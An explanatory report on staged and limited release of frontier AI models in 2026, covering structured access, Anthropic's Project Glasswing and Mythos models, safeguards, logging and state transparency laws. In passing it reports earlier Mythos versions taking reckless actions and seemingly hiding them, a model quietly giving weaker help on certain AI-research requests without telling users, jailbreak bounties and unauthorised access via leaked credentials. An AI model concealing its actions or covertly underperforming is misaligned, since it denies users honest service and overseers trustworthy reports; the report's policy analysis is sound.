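# Limited release of powerful AI systems before general availability, and its effect on oversight

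## Limited release and the question it raises for oversight

AI developers usually release a powerful new system in stages, first to their own staff, then to outside testers and a few chosen organisations, and finally to ordinary customers. A release is limited when people outside the developer use a system that the developer does not yet offer to all customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, both introduced frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) this way in 2026.

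Limited release can both help and hinder regulators. It may reveal faults that testing missed while few people can be harmed by them. But the system is already in real use, possibly before any public body has examined it, and people who have reorganized their work around it may not want to give it up.

### The path to general availability

The developer's own staff use the system first, inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this version as often the least restricted. Staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them read company code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of this stage, starts from the premise that developers will deploy the most advanced future systems internally before deploying them anywhere else.

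Outside testers get access next. They try to break the system or measure what it can do, often under research terms, which allow use only for research, testing or evaluation. Selected partners then get access and use the system for their own purposes. When the developer vets these organisations or people, the arrangement is called trusted access, and the version they get often has fewer safeguards than the public one.

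A public preview is wider, but the word "preview" alone doesn't show how many people have access. Google Cloud's *Product launch stages* defines a preview as a product that customers can test without any promise of support. Google intends most previews for test environments only, and they last about six months on average. The company used to distinguish early access, alpha and beta, but in *And then there were two* (2020) Google Cloud reduced its launch stages to preview and general availability. "Preview" can now mean anything from a closed test with invited users to a broad public trial. AI developers use the term even more loosely. OpenAI's "limited preview" of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 went to 20 partners, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*.

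A system is generally available once any ordinary customer who accepts the standard terms can use it. The wait varies widely. OpenAI expected to make GPT-5.6 generally available within weeks. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users got the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, days after the first organisations. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with no plan to make it generally available, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted.

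### From GPT-2 to structured access

Accounts of staged release in AI usually start with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had built it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the release dates: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions tended to write more coherently, and OpenAI feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. Staging the release over nine months gave OpenAI time to learn from the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones.

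Four research institutions studied the model in the meantime, under non-commercial agreements or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but no clear sign of anyone acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues qualified this finding, since monitoring forums reveals little about governments or sophisticated criminals.

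Students replicated the model before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and one group published its version partly to show that replication was feasible. Other people built code-completion tools, writing assistants and chatbots with the sizes already released. OpenAI then cited the variety of these uses as a reason for confidence in releasing larger sizes. This is a weak early example of existing use strengthening the case for more use, but it isn't evidence about regulators, because OpenAI made the decision itself.

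OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and kept the model on its own servers. Approved users reached it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this as an early example of structured access, a general approach based on controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes, and with which functions. Other controls stop users from modifying or copying the model to escape those limits.

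The argument for structured access starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file and a tool. A developer who hands over the file cannot take it back, and whoever receives it can pass it on. Hosting the model instead lets people use it without having the file, which Shevlane compares to giving them a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can watch what users do, block those who break the rules and withdraw a function that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane classes the release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because the smaller sizes were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing prevented users from modifying them.

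*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder to control. A downloadable model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can obtain its trained parameters and the developer cannot revoke access. A limited release can reach this level by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, but the parameters leaked 12 days later.

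### Why "staged release" has become vague

For GPT-2, "staged release" meant publishing a weaker version, studying what happened, and then publishing the full one. Developers who host their models can limit access in many more ways. They can start with few users, or with many users and low usage limits. They can leave out fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), withhold software that lets the model carry out long tasks, or open most functions to everyone and the dangerous ones to only a few users. The term now covers all of these approaches, so it no longer means much more than starting with limited access and fixing what goes wrong.

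Others use the term differently. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a study of openness in AI, described stages that begin with research papers, continue with an API and end with the model's parameters. In Solaiman's gradient, gradual release is both one of the six levels and a way of moving between the others. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and ended as a downloadable model.

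All these uses describe a planned sequence of limited releases, each wider or less restricted than the last. This definition doesn't specify how long a stage lasts or what would make a developer stop. Solaiman found no standard time frame, only that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. If a developer fixes the dates in advance and sets no conditions for stopping, the sequence is a launch schedule rather than a safeguard, even if it is called staged.

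A limited release is most useful when a model is much more capable than those already on sale and the developer's other precautions are weak. There is little new to discover in a model that is only slightly more capable, and a limited release adds less if the developer tests well before release and catches misuse afterwards.

### What a limited release is for

Limited releases have different purposes, which imply different end points. One purpose is to learn about faults. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that its safeguards might block legitimate work, and that it wanted to find out whether customers could still complete normal tasks. This purpose ends when new use stops revealing new faults.

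A second purpose of limited release is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave companies and organisations that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses in that software. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) gives a similar reason for initially restricting Astra to businesses. When this is the purpose, the length of the limited release depends on how quickly defenders can make repairs.

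Keeping dangerous functions away from people who would misuse them is a separate aim, and it may mean restricting access indefinitely. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with a wider group of defenders to follow, while it prepared to release the rest of the model soon.

Some releases are limited because of computing capacity rather than danger. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, only to selected customers until it had more capacity. A limited release can also simply be a way to start selling early. OpenAI published prices for GPT-5.6 along with the preview, and Google Cloud typically announces final prices at the preview stage so that customers can plan.

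One release often serves several of these purposes, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge. Companies that want to learn about faults and those that want early revenue will both recruit large customers with demanding work, but they will respond differently when a serious fault appears during the release.

### The claim in four links

The worry about limited release is a chain of cause and effect:

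1. People outside the developer begin to use the system before formal review, an assessment by a public body, or one that the law requires, that can delay, condition or stop a release.

2. Use spreads, to more organisations and into more of their work.

3. Users become dependent on the system, so that losing it would cost them much more than never having had it.

4. Oversight weakens, because a public body that could once have restricted the system cheaply now faces an installed base, the users and organisations that have already built it into their work.

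The conclusion depends on all four links. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 24%. So it is worth asking what would count as evidence for each link.

Whether use begins before formal review depends partly on the law. A law whose duties start only at general availability would support the concern that it does, if partners were already doing paid work by then. A law that applies from the first outside user, or from internal use, would count against it, provided someone enforces the law. Kwon and Casper found that the duties in current rules apply mainly to external release. This counts against the simplest version of the concern, because partners are external and a limited release may therefore trigger those duties.

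Actual arrangements can be just as hard to classify. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the US government for a month before the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that the government had approved the names of the first partners, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. The difference matters because a power to approve partners begins to look like formal review, while receiving a list of them does not.

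The spread of a system during limited release should be measurable by the number of organisations, accounts, and products that rely on it. Counting only organisations would be misleading, because a single cloud provider or bank can deliver a model's output to millions of people who never signed up for it. Limited release does not lead to wide use if partners remain few, keep the system in test environments, or stop using it when the trial ends.

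People easily confuse dependence with usefulness. If a system is worth *b* a month to a firm, the firm forgoes *b* a month whether it never has the system or loses it after a year, but in the second case it also bears a switching cost *s*, which is the money, time and performance lost in rebuilding software, retraining staff or moving to another supplier. Dependence means that *s* is large. A firm can value a tool highly and still have an *s* near zero if it can replace the tool with a rival's model within hours. Popularity and revenue are therefore weak evidence of dependence. Failed attempts to switch, long disruption after an outage, and the loss of the staff who used to do the work are much better evidence.

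The best evidence for the last link would be a public body softening or dropping a restriction and giving existing users as the reason. Inaction proves little, since an authority may leave a popular system alone because it is safe. Forced withdrawals count against the link. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported that in June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that Anthropic shut off all access because it could not reliably comply. So a government can act against models already in use. But the case is a poor test of what happens after a year, because Fable 5 was a recent release and its users had had little time to grow dependent on it.

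### The rival claim

There is an equally serious case that limited release strengthens oversight, because a small first release yields evidence that laboratory tests cannot. Testers work from a list of possible failures, but customers connect a model to old databases, give it tasks that nobody anticipated and leave it running over the weekend. NDTV Profit quotes OpenAI as admitting, "No evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow." A regulator that insists on finishing all review before any outside use would have to decide without evidence from that use.

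A developer that forgoes limited release can still use the system internally, where outsiders see almost nothing. According to Kwon and Casper, external use produces user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use produces none of these. On this view, even 20 partners are an improvement on secrecy, because they are separate organisations with their own interests and reasons to complain.

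Developers that host a system can also act on what they find. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the developer's options as monitoring, limits on use, revocation, better safeguards and discontinuation. They propose that public bodies decide who gets access to which class of system. Shevlane had earlier suggested that governments could set the terms of structured access, in response to the complaint that it concentrates power in developers.

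Limited release helps oversight only if real use exposes faults that testing missed, someone other than the developer hears of them, and that person can act before the release widens. Any of these conditions can fail. Developers choose trusted partners partly because they are unlikely to misuse the system, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the system will fare with the general public. Partners may also keep quiet about the faults they find. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, recommends audits during a staged release and notes the perception that auditors risk losing early access if they share unflattering results. To address this, it proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access.

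The rival claim would gain support if partners found a fault that earlier tests had missed, and the finding led to a delay or a repair before general availability. It would count heavily against the claim if previews always widened on schedule, whatever the partners reported.

Both claims can be true of the same release. Each further month of use can teach overseers more about a system, but may also make it more disruptive to withdraw. The main disagreement is about whether the knowledge or the disruption grows faster, and that probably differs between a model that a security team tries out for a month and one that a bank builds into its payment systems.

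## How a limited release is run

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates each part of a limited release. The model is general-purpose, but Anthropic found that it could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Because criminals could use the same skill, Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that would use it to repair software, through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026.

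### Who chooses the participants

Anthropic picked the first participants itself. It named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. For the next group, it looked for organisations whose code is so widely relied on that a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

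Published counts of participants differ. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives twelve launch partners, which is right only if Anthropic counts as its own partner. Some accounts put an expansion to 200 organisations in May, but Anthropic still counted about 50 on May 22 and announced about 150 more on June 2. The new organisations also had to meet security requirements before they got access, so fewer than 200 were probably using the model that day. Anthropic's own announcements give this series:

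| Date in 2026 | Who could use the restricted model | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Launch partners and other maintainers of critical software | 11 named partners besides Anthropic, and more than 40 others |
| May 22 | The same group | About 50 |
| June 2 | New organisations in more than 15 countries, once they met the security requirements | About 150 more, so about 200 in all |
| August 21 | Business customers, who receive the results of security scans but cannot prompt the model | Anyone on a Claude Enterprise plan |
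| October 6 | Organisations and individual security professionals | Anyone whose application Anthropic approves |

Some public bodies joined as users. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access in June. Agencies that use the model learn what it can do, but access alone gives them no power over its release. The US government had more influence, because Anthropic worked with it on the June expansion and now reviews applications for the highest tier of access "in collaboration with" it. It is unclear from that phrase whether officials can veto an applicant.

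In October Anthropic largely replaced invitations with applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. An individual researcher can apply with a photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They must show evidence of that work, such as professional certifications, and can have up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows up to 25 users per organisation. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

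Six months after the launch, a freelance bug hunter could apply for a model that Anthropic had first reserved for about 50 organisations. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards by tier, so the freelancer doesn't get the same version as a power-grid tester. How limited the release is depends on both the number of users and what each of them can make the model do.

### What participants agree to

The launch partners agreed to use Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic promised them and the other participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. These prices were in place from the first day of what Anthropic called a "research preview".

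Confidentiality matters for oversight because partners bound by it cannot easily warn anyone about problems. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, denied that Glasswing ever had a specific non-disclosure agreement, but partners had asked for confidentiality and the agreements they signed included it. About five weeks into the programme, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code as they saw fit. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) describes this as a revision of Anthropic's earlier position. The change was meant to help other companies fix flaws like those the partners found, and it isn't clear whether it also covers faults in the model itself.

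The October terms restrict how approved users can share the model. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service. Its staff may run the model and give clients a finished report, but they may not let clients prompt it or see its raw output. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

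### Which safeguards are on

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with its safeguards on, and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards off.

The safeguards depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice of the switch. The same happens with suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch, and that in those sessions the public version performed as well as the restricted one. It also planned a third arrangement for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards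 on.

This differs from the release of GPT-2, in which early users got a model that was worse at everything. The public now gets almost the whole model at once, and only a few dangerous subjects remain under limited release. A fault in other work, such as a long accounting task, would therefore reach ordinary customers on the first day unless earlier testers had found it. Glasswing was poorly suited to finding such a fault because its partners were doing security work. Anthropic also gave some customers early access to Fable 5 for other tasks. One of them, the payments company Stripe, reported that the model had changed code throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

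OpenAI uses a similar split. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it gives unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. In September, OpenAI split GPT-6 Astra the same way, holding back only the advanced cybersecurity functions.

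Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a public model of the same class. OpenAI released Astra to its first business users and then, a few days later, to paying ChatGPT users. A few days is long enough to find out whether a safeguard blocks ordinary work, but far too short for research on social effects, which Solaiman estimates takes at least weeks.

### What the developer logs

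With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The retained traffic helps Anthropic recognise attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests and find cases where a classifier blocked harmless work.

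Anthropic accommodates some customers that cannot let a supplier keep their data. A customer that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work under the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative that would run automated monitoring on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

These records would be valuable to an overseer because they show what users asked for and what they got. But Anthropic lists only its own uses for them, and with a 30-day limit, a public body that began an inquiry in the third month would find most of the first month's traffic gone. Longer retention would help investigators but give customers less privacy.

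### What decides that access widens

Anthropic made wider release depend on safeguards. In April it planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview. On May 22 it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On June 2 it wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" such safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5, whose safeguards it judged "robust enough for a general release".

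Anthropic had said in late May that it expected a general release within weeks, so the work was probably well advanced by June 2 and the sequence less abrupt than it looks. As evidence for its judgement, Anthropic said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a contest that pays people for finding faults) without finding a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had however made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

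However, Anthropic's public condition didn't include a number. The company wanted safeguards strong enough "to reliably prevent misuse", and nobody outside it could have used that phrase on June 1 to tell whether it was ready. The evidence Anthropic then published came from tests of the safeguards, not from partners' experience over the previous two months. On this account, the limited stage gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards, but the results of that stage didn't determine when it ended.

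Competition also put time pressure on limited releases. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and it feared that some would release them without safeguards. A head start for defenders is worth little after that, so Anthropic had a reason to widen access even while it was unsure of its safeguards. Computing capacity also affected access. Subscribers got Fable 5 at no extra cost for only two weeks at first, because Anthropic couldn't predict demand.

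### How the stage ends

Mythos Preview never became generally available. Its users could upgrade to Mythos 5 at less than half the price, and everyone else got Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models in June after a US government order, but the two lines have otherwise continued side by side. In September, Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Mythos 5.2 followed in November, again only for vetted organisations, at $8 and $40 per million tokens.

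The limited stage ended in June for the public version, Fable 5, but continues for the restricted version, Mythos 5, which is now a product line with its own prices. A rule that takes effect at general availability would have applied to Fable 5 from June 9 but might never apply to Mythos 5, even though both are the same underlying model.

In August, Anthropic also began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through its product Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this kind of access is much safer, because the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly.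 The argument is sound for misuse, but restricting access this way doesn't reduce dependence on Anthropic, since a hospital that relies on such a product would lose its scans if Anthropic withdrew the model.

### Access that nobody had approved

Bloomberg News reported on April 21 that, despite the restrictions, a few members of a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. They reportedly got in with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models. Drafts of Anthropic's announcement had already leaked in March.

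The incident is little evidence of how well Anthropic chose its partners, because access was reportedly gained through leaked information and not through a partner who broke the rules. Vetting applicants can't stop people who get in without applying, but measures against stolen credentials can help, and the October terms include several. Applicants for every tier must replace the keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days, and those in the higher tiers must also use company-controlled devices and run background checks on staff.

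Hosting the model limited the damage. The intruders reportedly got only the use of it, which Anthropic can cut off once it notices.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

To give defenders a head start, the project had to get flaws fixed as well as found. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

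Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures, but they can check part of Anthropic's own work on open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the numbers reported and patched by May 22, and Anthropic (2026) publishes later totals on a dashboard:

| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
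| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

These totals cover all Claude models, so not every flaw can be attributed to Mythos Preview. They also undercount fixes, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Even so, far more flaws have been found than fixed. External security firms had confirmed 6,009 candidate flaws as real by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to the maintainers. Anthropic sent the maintainers another 3,225 candidates without external confirmation, and some of these may be false alarms.

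Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, cannot keep up with the vulnerability reports, and some asked Anthropic to send them more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks they patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard in November. The main obstacle to repair was a shortage of people to check and fix flaws, and early access to a better model does not reduce that shortage.

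Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, disputes some of the counts. About five months into the project, he found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard showed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He could not explain the difference but suspected that Anthropic had reviewed the ledger too little. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check his count against the ledger.

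He also found that Claude exaggerates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's own checks, reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of a sample that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. If the partners relied on the model's ratings for their 10,000 flaws, a similar correction would leave about 6,000, which is still a large number for one month.

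Garrity's doubts about false alarms are less persuasive. He questioned how Anthropic could claim that 91.4% of its findings were real when the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Both can be true, because Anthropic counts a finding as real when a reviewer confirms the bug, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't think it worth fixing. The 91.4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many findings were useful. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports and judged one to be a genuine vulnerability.

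The security writer Bruce Schneier objected more broadly, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so that others can later verify that it hasn't altered the record. This answers part of the complaint, but others can't use the fingerprints to check the partners' totals, which are the more impressive ones.

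Schneier also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. This is some evidence against his claim, but it is not conclusive, because carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding a flaw.

### Whether a limited stage changed a wider release

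None of this yet shows that partners' experience improved the model released to the public, and the case for limited release needs that evidence. Anthropic came close to promising such an improvement. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic committed to using its findings to inform later releases and their safeguards. But those findings came mainly from testing and from Anthropic's own use of the model.

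The announcement of Fable 5 mentions no fault that a Glasswing partner found in the model. It credits the partners with securing software, and its quotations from early customers read as praise. Anthropic visibly learned from the partners only about how to run the programme. It relaxed confidentiality, recruited from industries that the first group had barely covered, and shifted its support from finding flaws towards repairing them. Partners may have reported faults in the model privately, and Anthropic may have fixed them, but an overseer could not distinguish this from a stage in which nobody reported anything.

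Public criticism led to one documented change to Fable 5. The system card disclosed that the model would detect certain requests about developing frontier models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, as Willison noted when he linked to Wired's report. The partners may have had little chance to object, since the policy concerned AI researchers rather than people securing software. This is the weakness of learning from a selected group, which may not include the users most likely to notice a problem.

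### Internal use as the first stage, and sometimes the last

By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff had been using the model for six weeks and many partners for several weeks. Anthropic made an early version available internally on February 24, after its own 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes this review as new and overlooked.

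Anthropic's staff came to use the model widely, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models, according to the system card, as quoted in a forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. In rare cases the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. Nearly all the severe incidents involved those earlier versions, and Anthropic considered the final one greatly improved, though not entirely free of the problem. The published evidence is therefore better for faults found inside the company than for faults found among its partners. Outsiders can observe internal use least, and this evidence is public only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

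Some models may never be released beyond the internal stage, according to an Axios investigation that the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) summarised on November 24. The investigation drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said the companies' next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but had become harder to control in internal tests. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories and halting the training of more advanced ones.

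Neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models. OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use a week before the report appeared. Anthropic had delayed one stage of training to strengthen safety. The reports are therefore good evidence that there is a debate, but they give little indication of what the companies will do.

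A model can be very useful without being on sale. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, produced with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. A company with such a model has strong reasons to keep using it internally even if it decides that nobody else should have it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risks.

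## When a limited release triggers legal duties

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a safety report by the time the first outside customer can use a new frontier model. A preview with a few partners usually triggers this duty. The European Union's AI Act is similar, but only supply on the EU market triggers its duties. None of these laws lets an authority approve or refuse a frontier model before release.

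Under these laws, therefore, use can begin before formal review, which is the first step in the concern about limited release. But a developer that skipped the partner stage and released its model to everyone would not face a formal review either.

### What counts as deployment in California

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

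The duty to publish depends on the definition of "deploy". In AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), to deploy is to "make a frontier model available to a third party" for "use, modification, copying ...". The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't mention payment, so a free trial for a single company can count.

The law exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This covers a security firm that attacks the model to find its weaknesses and a university that measures what the model can do. A research licence doesn't guarantee the exemption. A biologist who uses a model to design proteins is doing research but not evaluating the model, so giving her access looks like deployment.

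Partner previews are harder to classify because partners often test a model while using it for their own work. The definition doesn't specify whether the user's purpose or the developer's counts. Project Glasswing was clearly a deployment if the user's purpose counts, since the partners used Mythos Preview to repair their own software. But if the developer's purpose counts, a company could call almost any preview an evaluation. OpenAI, for example, wanted to learn from its GPT-5.6 preview whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

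The user's purpose is a better test of whether the exception applies than whether the developer learns from the release. Every developer learns something from its early customers, so the second test would extend the exception to the first months of nearly any product. OpenAI also published prices along with the preview, which suggests that evaluation wasn't its only aim. Stripe's early access to Fable 5 is harder to classify, because the company was trying out an unreleased model but also using it for real work on its own code.

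Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview. SB 53 accepts a system card in place of a separate report if the card contains the required information, so publishing one is consistent with treating the preview as a deployment. But it is weak evidence of Anthropic's legal view, because developers were publishing such documents before any law required them.

### What the developer must publish

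The developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, the languages and types of output the model supports, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

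The developer can publish the report as late as the day of release, so partners may be using the model before anyone outside the company has read the report. The developer can also redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security if published, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

Another report is due only when the developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Moving the same model from 50 partners to millions of customers doesn't count as a modification, so a step like OpenAI's wider release of GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users would not by itself require a new report.

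It is less clear whether changing the safeguards creates a modified version. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. One assessment could cover both if "version" means the trained model, but removing the cybersecurity safeguards could require a separate one if it means the product people use. SB 53 leaves much of this decision to the developer. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

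The timing of the report limits what an overseer can learn from a limited release. The report contains the developer's assessment from before the partners started work, and the law doesn't require a second report on what the partners found.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. Unauthorised access counts only if it involves the model's parameters and results in death or injury. By published accounts, the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview met neither condition, so Anthropic had no duty to report it under this part of the definition.

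### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act was stricter before it was amended. According to PYMNTS, the original text prohibited deployments that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

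*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one close to California's. The new article drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployments and sets maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. California's SB 53 likewise followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed.

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines "deploy" in the same words as SB 53, with the same exception, so a trial, a research licence or a partner preview should get the same treatment in both states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on another developer's model are not frontier developers, so partners have no duties of their own. For example,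 a bank could pass a model's output to millions of customers during a limited release without having to report to New York under this law.

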